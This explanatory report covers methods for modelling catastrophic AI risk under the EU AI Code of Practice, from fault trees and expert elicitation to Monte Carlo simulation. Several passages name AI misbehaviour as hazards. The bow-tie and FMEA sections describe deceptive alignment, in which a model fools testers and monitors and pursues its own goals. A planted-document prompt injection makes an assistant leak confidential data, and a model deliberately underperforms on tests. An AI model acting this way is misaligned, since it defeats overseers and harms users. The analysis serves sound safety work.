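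A new paper on risk modelling can change what companies must do only if the Code requires state-of-the-art modelling, outside research can set that standard, someone with authority recognises the paper as an improvement, and the AI Office can make companies follow it. The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, and its phrase "the forefront of relevant research" is easily broad enough to include outside research.

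Getting a paper recognised as the state of the art is harder, because the Code doesn't appoint anyone to certify methods and a company can deny that a new paper is an improvement. The field is also so small that it is hard to say where its forefront is. Jan and Charbel reviewed the literature, partly using the AI model Claude, and found fewer than ten papers that model catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Their Google Scholar search for "AI risk modelling" and similar phrases returned 123 results, compared with 10,300 for "AI evaluation". The newest method for a given risk may be the only one, and it may be untested, so a company could reasonably prefer an older method with a track record in another industry, such as nuclear power.

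A developer's obligations also depend on whether a paper contains a method or a finished model. Measure 3.3 requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, such as a good procedure for collecting expert estimates, but not to adopt someone else's finished model of, say, an engineered pandemic. A developer that comes across such a model while gathering background information must take it into account, but could still replace the model's assumptions with its own.

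Enforcement is also weaker than the post suggests. The AI Office doesn't approve models before launch. Article 55 of the AI Act mentions the state of the art in the duty to evaluate models, but not in the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks (both quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). To fine a company over an outdated modelling method, the Commission would therefore probably have to argue that the method made the whole assessment inadequate. Non-signatories of the Code, such as Meta, haven't committed to state-of-the-art modelling.

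Jan and Charbel want researchers to run workshops and surveys to agree on the best risk models and methods, which the AI Office could then force companies to apply. They acknowledge that experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) disagree about the risks by a factor of about 100, which could make agreement difficult. Companies may also have better risk models in-house, in which case outsiders couldn't see the state of the art.

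A single paper therefore probably doesn't bind signatories, but it can make an older method harder to defend. If the paper shows that the older method misses a common type of attack, the AI Office can ask a signatory why it still uses it. The case for expecting signatories to use a new method would be much stronger if experts agreed on it and the AI Office endorsed it in guidance, although the pressure would then come mainly from the AI Office.

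### When a better method requires a new assessment

A better method may also appear after a developer has launched its model. Measure 7.6's examples of grounds for updating a Model Report include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods", but the measure doesn't mention improvements in risk modelling.

However, the same example covers developments that "for other reasons suggest that the systemic risk assessment conducted is materially inaccurate". Under the glossary, systemic risk assessment includes risk analysis, which in turn includes modelling and estimation. A better modelling method can therefore trigger an update, but only if it suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A material improvement in evaluation methods is itself listed as a ground for an update.

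In the earlier example of criminal groups attacking large companies, the expected damage with the AI model was €60 million a year. If a new method gave an estimate of €65 million, the case for accepting the risk would probably still hold, but at €600 million the developer would almost certainly have to update its report. The developer may not know which result it will get until it applies the new method, and Measure 7.6 doesn't clearly require it to try. A paper showing that the old method had underestimated several real attacks would be a good reason to try the new one, but a paper that merely proposed a more elaborate technique probably wouldn't be.

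New methods can also come in through regular reviews. Developers must review their Framework at least every 12 months and keep it at least state-of-the-art. They must also do a full risk assessment for the six-monthly reports on their most capable models. But they can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and a developer that wants to keep its old risk model will presumably argue that it is.

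## How are the paths from a model to a catastrophe mapped?

Most methods for mapping how an AI model could lead to a catastrophe draw on older methods that safety engineers use to map accidents. In some, the analyst starts from a harm and looks for its causes, while in others the analyst starts from a trigger or a faulty part and works out what could follow. Either way, the result should be a risk scenario that runs from hazard to harm. Touzet and colleagues add that the scenario should state which conditions must already hold and where a safeguard could stop the chain of events.

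### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst picks one harm, the "top event", and asks what could bring it about. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, until the causes are simple enough to study. Each event is connected to its causes by a gate, either an AND gate, which means all the causes must occur, or an OR gate, which means one is enough.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its causes include convincing fakes, human overseers who fail to spot them, micro-targeting that delivers them to persuadable voters, and a platform's recommendation algorithm that amplifies them. A plausible tree has an AND gate at the top, over convincing fakes, failed detection and delivery, and an OR gate under delivery, because either micro-targeting or amplification could deliver the fakes. Putting amplification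 directly under an OR gate at the top would be less plausible, because it would imply that an algorithm could destabilise the election without any fakes.

A fault tree yields a list of "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm. This tree has two, and both include fakes and failed detection. One also includes micro-targeting, and the other includes amplification. Better detection would block both routes, but a ban on micro-targeting would leave the amplification route open.

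If each cause has a probability, the tree also gives the overall probability of the harm. Suppose a harm occurs if A and B both happen, or if C happens, and the three causes are independent, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The probability of the harm is then about 0.03.

Route through A and B: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Neither route succeeds: (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.9702

Harm occurs: 1 − 0.9702 = 0.0298, or 2.98%

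Now suppose that the analyst overlooked D, another independent cause that is enough on its own and has a probability of 0.05. The true figure is

1 − 0.9702 × 0.95 = 0.0783, or 7.8%.

This example shows why completeness is the method's weak point. The analyst had the right probabilities for A, B and C and made no arithmetic mistakes, but still found well under half of the risk. Better estimates of the three known causes wouldn't have helped, and the analyst couldn't have told from the calculation that D was missing.

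Leaving D out of the tree also distorts priorities. A safeguard that halves the probability of A then appears to cut the risk by a third, from 2.98% to 1.99%. With D included, the same safeguard cuts it by about an eighth, from 7.8% to 6.9%, and the developer would probably do better to work on D.

An incomplete tree can also overstate the risk. If the route through A and B needs a third event that the analyst forgot, it is less likely than it looks. For deliberate attacks, however, missing routes are the greater worry, because attackers look for routes that defenders have left open.

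One partial remedy is a "leak" term, an extra branch that stands for every cause the analyst hasn't listed. A leak of 0.05 would have corrected the total here without anyone identifying D. But someone has to guess its size, and it doesn't show what to fix. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI call the term important but set it to zero for simplicity. They don't claim to have included every path.

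### Event trees and bow-tie diagrams

To build an event tree, the analyst starts from a trigger and works forward, adding a branch wherever something could go either way. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model without sufficient safeguards, and the model can devise highly convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving attackers access). The first branch is whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, the next is whether existing defences detect the new method. If they don't, the last is whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. These branches lead to four outcomes, ranging from no attack to widespread power failure.

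A fault tree shows the many ways to reach one harm, whereas an event tree shows the many outcomes of one trigger and the safeguards that determine which outcome occurs. Engineers often use both, with a fault tree to explain why a safeguard in the event tree might fail. This event tree leaves out attackers who steal the model before its release. Attackers can also learn from a failed attempt and try again, so the branch where the defences work may describe only the first attempt.

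A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees around a critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. It also shows the barriers that could interrupt either side. For instance, the critical event might be that people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. On the left is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but pursues others. The preventive barriers include adversarial testing and limits on computing power. On the right, the agent acquires resources and pursues its own goals, and the barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown and a prepared incident response.

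The diagram makes it easy to see whether a developer has planned for anything beyond prevention, but it can also make the barriers look more independent than they are. A model that can deceive its testers may also deceive the people who monitor it after launch, in which case two barriers fail for the same reason.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Here the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect, and lists the failures in a table with possible remedies. One part of an AI system might be its alignment training, in which reviewers rate the model's answers and the developer rewards the model for the ones they prefer. Touzet and colleagues give deceptive alignment as a possible failure. The cause is that training rewards answers that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the model later takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

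An extended version ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Deceptive alignment ranks high even if unlikely, because it could be catastrophic and is by definition hard to detect.

Analysing a system part by part is better for finding breakdowns than misuse. If a criminal asks a model for malicious software and gets it, the model's coding ability has not failed. The analyst will find this risk only by treating the safeguards as a separate part that can fail.

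### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed for accidents that can happen without any part breaking. The analyst describes the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives instructions and receives feedback. The analyst then looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

In the example from Touzet and colleagues, the system is a company's process for releasing a model's answers. An automated "policy engine" checks each answer, and a human team monitors the model and can override the engine. A user disguises a request for a biological laboratory protocol, the engine approves the answer, and the team overrides it too late. A malicious actor now has step-by-step instructions for making a new pathogen.

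The analysis yields a list of unsafe actions and the conditions that allow them, which a developer can turn into requirements. For example, the engine might have to hold back any laboratory protocol until a person has read it. STPA covers the organisation around a model better than the other techniques do. It doesn't produce a probability, and it is less useful once anyone can download the model, because the developer then controls very little of what happens.

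### A wider search for hazards

The older techniques work best when engineers know the parts of a system and how they fail. In a power grid, they can map the generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note that nobody can break a modern AI model down into parts in this way. The model may also get round its safeguards in a way that no event tree includes. They write that, to a traditional risk assessor, the model is like a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

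The researchers, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, keep fault and event trees as tools but begin with a much broader search. Assessors go through four kinds of "aspects":

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, the areas of life where harm could occur, from individual health to ecosystems.

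The assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask which new harms become possible. For example, they ask at what level of reasoning a model could manipulate people effectively, even with no new knowledge or access. They look for harms from competence as well as failure, so a model that is very good at helping criminals counts as a hazard. They also consider combinations of the two, such as a model that plans well but is poor at foreseeing side effects, which might carry out a dangerous plan very efficiently.

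The assessors then trace each hazard to a harm. In one case, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base, and an attacker plants one that contains hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document. When it later retrieves the text to answer a routine question, it follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can trace such a path forward from the assistant's abilities or backward from the loss of privacy. If they find a harm by working backward that they missed when working forward, their map had a gap.

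The method includes a list of ways harm spreads, which helps analysts identify slower harms. Suppose an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. Each error may be small, but the errors accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors come to rely on these models. Eventually the health of a whole group of patients suffers. An analyst who started from a single dramatic top event could easily miss this.

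Broad coverage means less depth, which Wisakanto and colleagues accept, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The work also grows quickly when assessors study how aspects combine, since 40 aspects form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The method makes the study of pairs optional, and for larger groups it relies on threats that people already know of or can imagine. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming".

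The search isn't complete either, so a cause like D could still go unnoticed if nobody thought of it. The upper levels of the list aim to cover everything, but the specific hazards at the bottom are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. Expert reviewers liked the method's structure, but that doesn't show that assessors find more hazards with it than with a simple checklist. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still in early user testing.

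### Sorting risks by their characteristics

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes a lighter approach. It describes each risk along seven dimensions and then maps one path to harm in a flowchart. The table gives the entries for weapons of mass destruction and for gradual loss of control, in which people lose their autonomy as AI displaces human labour.

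| Dimension | Question | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed or fail at its task? | Competent | Variable in the text, competent in the summary |
| Entity | Do humans or AI systems cause the harm? | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Is there one agent or several that interact? | Single agent | Multi-agent |
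| Linearity | Is the path direct, or are there feedback loops? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm extend to people outside the activity? | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | First-order | Variable in the text, first-order in the summary |

Each entry points to general safeguards and sometimes to a technique. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods such as STPA for non-linear ones. The flowcharts show where more specific measures could help. In the biological flowchart, someone develops and releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. The developer could limit what the tool can do, and a government could prepare to contain an outbreak.

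Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the entries show this. Two of the entries for gradual loss of control differ between the text and the summary. It is also odd that the reach of weapons of mass destruction is labelled "internalised", which means that harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. Most victims of a pandemic would have had no part in causing it. A developer that chose its safeguards from the table might therefore overlook measures that protect outsiders.

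The flowcharts are easy to manage because they show only one scenario for each of six risks and include no probabilities or severities. They cover environmental damage and geopolitical conflict but not harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the Code has to analyse. A signatory could use them as a first sketch but would need many more paths to support a launch decision.

### Choosing scenarios by actor, target and vector

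Murray and colleagues wanted scenarios detailed enough to quantify, so they chose only a few. They describe each possible cyber attack by its actor, its target and its "vector", or type of attack. The actors come from the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors from an analysis of real incidents in which people tried to use AI for cyber attacks. Together these give 560 combinations.

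The team then removes implausible combinations, such as amateurs who attack well-guarded military targets, and favours attacks that have been common. It also looks for scenarios in which AI would improve attackers' skills, let them attack more often or make a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the chosen scenarios.

Next, the team breaks each scenario into steps, working backward from the successful attack much as in a fault tree. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of the AI model, but splitting a step can leave out some of the ways it could happen. An expert estimating whether state hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins, including methods that nobody has listed. If the risk model instead has separate steps only for phishing and software flaws, the estimate omits any other way in. The team therefore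 leaves a step whole when splitting it would add more error than it removes, typically because good data exist on how often the step succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

Murray and colleagues admit that the selection favours familiar attacks. Experts suggested to them that AI could lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with AI-driven computer worms. The team argues that this bias may be justified over a 12-month horizon, because new scenarios are probably a small part of the risk in that period.

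That may be true of the amount of damage, but the paper came out in December 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Such agents have no obvious place on a scale of human hackers. The attack shows that a scenario without a human attacker can become real within a year, and that rarity in the past is a poor reason to leave a scenario out, although one incident doesn't show that such attacks make up much of the total risk.

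The paper's claim that the method is "designed to exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios" is too strong. The team says it gave up some breadth for depth and can't yet produce a figure for total risk. The method also excludes slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. A developer that used it could at least publish the combinations it had dropped, or send them to the AI Office, with its reasons, so that others could object.

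### Why a safety case doesn't replace the map

Much of the work on structured scenarios for AI has gone into safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help criminals break into hospital networks, arguing that it lacks the necessary skills and offering test results as evidence.

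A developer writing a safety case needs enough evidence to make the argument credible, whereas a risk modeller looks for the ways harm could occur. If the model can't help with a break-in, the developer doesn't have to work out which hospitals criminals would choose or how long an outage would last. But if the claim that it can't help turns out to be false, the developer won't have mapped what could happen next.

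Touzet and colleagues add that people writing safety cases often replace a claim they can't test with a related one that they can. For example, "the model can't help real attackers" might become "the model fails these exercises". The second claim may be true even when the first is false, in which case the safety case leaves out the path by which a real attacker could succeed.

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, made a more basic criticism in 2011. She argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for supporting evidence and disregard the rest. A persuasive argument can then hide failures that nobody has examined. She thought authors would do better to try to show that the system was unsafe. Wisakanto and colleagues add that authors may define the system's use so narrowly that inconvenient risks fall out of scope, and that one false claim can invalidate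 the whole argument.

Defenders of safety cases answer the charge of one-sidedness by pointing to "defeaters", the conditions under which an argument would fail. To find them, an author has to look for reasons why the system might be unsafe, much as Leveson recommended. Touzet and colleagues accept that this helps but point out that the search follows the structure of the argument rather than the order of events. An author will probably find how a stated claim could be false, but may miss a danger that no claim covers.

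Supporters also value safety cases because they make the reasoning explicit, so a regulator can see which assumption to challenge. This is a fair reply to the worry about a single false claim, because if a system's safety depends on one assumption, it is better to know. As for narrow scope, the UK AI Security Institute's research on safety cases includes evidence about where a system will be used, what harm it could do and how the company behind it works.

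A scenario map has these problems too. Its author may prefer reassuring evidence, and a fault tree that omits D looks as complete as one that includes it. But the map's author has to ask how harm could happen, which makes an omission somewhat more likely to be noticed.

A safety case can also use a scenario map as part of its evidence for the claim "we have identified the main hazards". It can combine this with evidence that doesn't belong to any chain of events, such as a mathematical proof that a piece of software meets its specification.

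Under the Code, a signatory needs something like both a safety case and a risk model. The justification in its Model Report is close to a safety case with defeaters, but risk modelling is a separate duty. A developer that sends the AI Office a convincing argument without the pathways to harm has therefore not done everything it agreed to do.

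## How are probabilities and damage estimated along those paths?

A map of the path from an AI model to a harm shows what would have to happen. Someone still has to estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. Murray and colleagues describe a six-step method that covers the whole task:

1. Choose the risk scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that an expert can estimate.
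3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each quantity changes as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario.

The team believes the method suits all four risks that the Code specifies, but has tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

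### The formula

For each scenario, the method multiplies four quantities:

expected damage a year = number of actors × attempts per actor a year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The earlier example of ten criminal groups used the same formula. The team estimates actors and attempts separately because AI can affect them in different ways. It may lead new people to commit crimes, and it may let existing criminals work faster.

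The probability of success is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, so the team splits it into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), the companion study on cyber attacks, takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 hacking tactics. If an attacker has to complete every step, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

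Some steps can be completed by more than one route. Suppose an attacker could get into a network through a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the attacker can try both and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, for example because a failed attempt alerts the victim, the chance depends on how often attackers pick each route, and is 25% if they pick each equally often.

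The cyber study's calculation treats each step as either a success or a failure, so it doesn't capture partial results. For example, an attacker might steal only half of the files, or get in but leave traces that make later steps harder.

### Estimating the baseline

The team estimates the baseline from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert then reviews the figures. One scenario involves ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team put the chance that attackers run their own code on a small company's machines at 50% (range 20% to 90%), and the chance that they then collect the files they want at 90% (range 75% to 95%). It warns that the source material for both estimates is weak, because attackers publish very little about their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks or never notice them.

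To test whether expert review would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the chance of running code from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he was the only reviewer in the test and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

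This baseline assumes little or no AI, so a developer judging a new model still has to account for the models criminals can already use. The developer could run the calculation twice, once with the benchmark scores of the best of those models and once with its own model's scores. The difference would be closer to the uplift from launching the new model.

### From a test score to a probability

Before launch, nobody can observe how much a model helps real criminals. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI, is a fairly close substitute, but it is expensive and soon out of date. There are still too few reports of AI-related incidents for statistical analysis. The team therefore relies on benchmarks, which are cheap to run on each new model. It chooses ones that researchers take seriously, that resemble the steps of the attack and on which even the best models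 score well below the maximum.

The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), which some scenarios depend on, so the experts have to guess a model's skill at deception from its skill with code.

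The team ranks the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selects about five. For each selected task, it asks experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten.

An expert might answer 5% for the easiest task, 10% for the middle one and 18% for the hardest. If the hardest task a new model can solve lies halfway between the middle task and the hardest, interpolation gives a success rate of 14%. The developer can reuse the experts' answers for later models in this way. But models don't all solve tasks in the same order, so the hardest task a model can solve is only an approximation of its ability. The answers also become less useful once models solve every task, because the benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong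 model from a much stronger one.

"Full access" means that the estimate ignores the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest including them later by multiplying by the chance that attackers get round them. This chance should multiply only the uplift, since criminals without access can still use their old methods. In the earlier example, the baseline was €20 million a year and the uplift €40 million. If criminals had a 50% chance of getting round the safeguards, the expected damage would be €20 million + 50% × €40 million = €40 million a year.

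### Asking the experts

Experts' offhand guesses are unreliable, partly because people overrate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent attack in the news. One established remedy is the Delphi method, a survey in several anonymous rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends the experts a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful participant to sway the others.

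Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA, which stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the scenario and the background data, makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group meets to talk about the estimates, especially those on which its members disagree most.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second, private estimate. Nobody has to change an answer, and the group doesn't have to agree.
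4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set of estimates.

The discussion helps uncover misunderstandings. Two experts may give different success rates because one pictures a company with a night-time security team and the other doesn't. Once they notice this, they can at least estimate success rates for the same kind of company.

For each quantity, the experts give four numbers, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the range. Starting with the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, and considering the extremes first makes them think about how the guess could be wrong. Murray and colleagues call the result a three-point estimate, after the best guess and the two ends of the range.

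The range shows how uncertain the expert is about an average. An expert who is almost sure that about 10% of attacks on hospitals succeed may give a range of 8% to 12%, even though some hospitals are easy to break into and others almost impossible.

For the ransomware scenario, each expert makes 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at five difficulty levels, and gives a range and a rationale for each. The team reduced this workload by leaving out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, where AI can't add much. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. They covered only one of the study's nine scenarios, and the team used language models instead of experts for the other eight.

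### Testing and weighting the experts

An expert is well calibrated if the events they consider 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Organisers can check this with calibration questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. For example, they might ask what share of companies hit by ransomware in a given year paid the ransom. If an expert gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and only five contain the true answer, the expert is probably overconfident and should widen the ranges.

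The mathematician Roger Cooke went further and used such questions to weight each expert's estimates. In his method, set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, giving a middle value and a 90% range for each. Cooke scores them on accuracy, meaning how well the true answers fit their stated probabilities. He also scores how informative their ranges are, because a range of 0% to 100% always contains the true answer but is useless. He multiplies the two scores to determine each expert's weight, and anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero.

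Suppose three experts put the success rate of an attack at 10%, 20% and 40%. With equal weights, the average is 23%. If their answers to the calibration questions earned them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined estimate would be

0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 16%.

Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises as practice but weight them all equally. Cooke's approach would give more weight to experts who estimate accurately on test questions than to those who are merely confident. But the test questions need known answers, so they mostly concern the past, which limits the approach for AI risk. Someone who knows the ransomware statistics well may be no better than anyone else at judging what criminals could do with an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Performance weights therefore seem more useful for estimating baselines than for estimating uplift.

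### Monte Carlo simulation

The team fits a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is, to every three-point estimate. Multiplying the experts' best guesses instead would give the wrong answer, because experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which differs from the average if the range is lopsided.

For probabilities, it uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%. For quantities such as the number of attempts, it uses a relative of the beta called the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*. Its average is

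(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

If the curve's limits are 1 and 11 attempts a year and the most likely value is 3, the average is (1 + 12 + 11) ÷ 6 = 4. An analyst who used 3 instead would understate the expected damage by a quarter. If an expert is only 80% confident in the range between their lowest and highest plausible values, the curve has to extend beyond that range, because the expert leaves a 20% chance that the true value lies outside it.

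In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each curve, puts the values into the formula and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. Three draws, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Groups | Attempts per group a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 12% | €15 million | €57.6 million |
| 14 | 2 | 6% | €40 million | €67.2 million |
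| 12 | 5 | 20% | €30 million | €360 million |

In the third draw, several values are high at once, and the damage is more than five times as large as in either of the other two. After 10,000 draws, the analyst can see how often this happens. If 9,000 results are below €200 million, the analyst can be 90% confident that expected damage is below that figure. This holds only if the curves are right, because running more draws doesn't correct a bad estimate.

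The team also takes all the estimates in a draw from one randomly chosen expert, because mixing experts can change the average. Suppose that expert A expects 5 groups with a success rate of 5%, and expert B expects 15 groups with a success rate of 15%. With three attempts per group and €20 million per success, A's figures imply €15 million a year and B's imply €135 million, for an average of €75 million. If half the draws instead combined one expert's number of groups with the other's success rate, the average would fall to €60 million.

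### Orders of magnitude instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues consider point estimates inappropriate for new or very rare events with little data. Assessors using their method choose from broad bands, each typically covering a factor of ten. Touzet and colleagues summarise the scheme as having six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine levels of likelihood. A matrix combines the two into ten levels of risk. Reference examples for each level help different assessors use the same scale.

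To find the likelihood, the assessor multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. This is much coarser than modelling a chain of ten or more steps, but much quicker, so assessors can cover many more hazards.

Bands are a good choice if experts can't say whether a probability is 1% or 5%, or if the decision would be the same in either case. For a new kind of pandemic, "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year" may be the most precise estimate anyone can defend. Bands also suit a first pass through a long list of hazards, to find the few that deserve detailed study.

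Bands are a poor choice for measuring uplift unless it is very large. A band from €10 million to €100 million would hide the earlier rise from €20 million to €60 million a year, just as the word "moderate" would. But a rise from €95 million to €105 million would move the risk up a band.

Uncertainty also grows quickly when an assessor multiplies probability bands. If three probabilities each lie between 1% and 10%, their product can be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Detailed chains have the same problem, but a simulation shows how likely the extremes are, whereas bands give only the limits. The detailed method is probably worth the effort for cyber attacks, which have decades of incident records. Loss of control has no comparable records, so bands are easier to defend there.

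### When one step depends on another

Suppose that an attack has four steps and that, on average, attackers succeed at each of them half the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

Now suppose that half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

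(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2 = 32.8%.

This is more than five times as high, although each step's success rate across all attackers is the same. Most unskilled attackers fail at the first step, so those who reach the second are mostly skilled. Among attackers who have passed all earlier steps, the success rate is 50% at the first step, 82% at the second, 89% at the third and 90% at the fourth. Multiplying these four rates gives 32.8%.

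An analyst can therefore get the right answer without modelling skill at all, by asking experts how likely each step is for an attacker who has already come this far. The cyber study does something close to this. It asks for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, and Murray and colleagues argue that this is equivalent because an attack that fails at any step fails as a whole. The argument holds if experts understand "success at the previous step" to include all the steps before it. An expert who took the words literally would answer 82% for each of the last three steps in this example, which gives

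0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 27.6%.

That is much better than 6.25% but still too low. The wording of the question therefore matters, especially for long chains.

Assuming independence understates the risk when attackers must complete several steps, but overstates it when they need only one of several routes to work. If there are two routes and each works half the time, independence gives a 75% chance of success. With the same mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, the chance is only 59%, because attackers who fail on one route are mostly unskilled and will probably fail on the other too.

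The four quantities in the main formula can also depend on each other. More criminals will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues don't model this link. As the example of experts A and B showed, expected damage is higher when the number of groups and the success rate rise together.

### Bayesian networks and copulas

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events it influences, with a table for each event that gives its probability under every combination of the events that influence it. In the four-step example, "attacker skill" would have an arrow to each step. The analyst would need nine numbers instead of four: the share of attackers who are skilled, and each step's success rate for skilled and for unskilled attackers.

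The network can also be used to update an estimate. If a company discovers that an intruder has passed the first step, the probability that the intruder is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the remaining three steps all succeed is 65.6%. If the company assumed the steps were independent, it would estimate that chance at 12.5% and might respond far too slowly.

The tables are hard to fill in. Average success rates for each step aren't enough, since they are 50% in both versions of the example. The analyst needs records that follow the same attackers from step to step, including the ones who failed, with some measure of their skill. Such records are rare, so experts usually have to supply the numbers. The tables also double in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so an event with three causes needs eight probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. The cyber study keeps its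 network simple partly for this reason. The simple network is good for estimating the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but analysts can't use it to answer every question about how one step affects another.

A copula is a function that links separate probability distributions without changing any of them. It is useful when two quantities are correlated but nobody knows why. Suppose an analyst has one distribution for the number of attacks a year and another for the damage per attack. The copula specifies how often high values of both occur together, and the simulation then draws pairs of values that follow this pattern.

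To choose a copula, the analyst needs many observations of both quantities together, such as the number of attacks and the average damage in each of many periods, because the separate curves don't show how the quantities are linked. If an analyst knows only that each of the four steps succeeds half the time, the chance that all four succeed could be anything from 0% to 50%. For catastrophes, it matters most whether extreme values occur together, and data on extremes are the scarcest. Copulas with the same overall correlation can treat extremes very differently. In the widely used Gaussian copula, for instance, the link fades for the most extreme values, so this copula can badly understate the chance that they occur together.

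Murray and colleagues leave copulas out of their cyber work for simplicity. They also point to a common cause that could matter more than any link between attack steps. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its test scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh the influence of any other quantity if the network included it.

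### How fully an estimate expresses uncertainty

In 1996 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels at which an analysis can deal with uncertainty. The table follows the summary by Touzet and colleagues, and its example statements about an AI model's cyber risk are invented.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | "The model can find software flaws." |
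| 1 | The worst case | "An attack could shut down the entire power grid." |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | "Damage is unlikely to exceed €1 billion a year." |
| 3 | A best estimate | "Expected damage is €60 million a year." |
| 4 | One curve with the probability of each level of damage | "There is a 10% chance of more than €200 million in a year." |
| 5 | Several curves that show how far experts or data disagree | "Experts put that chance at between 5% and 20%." |

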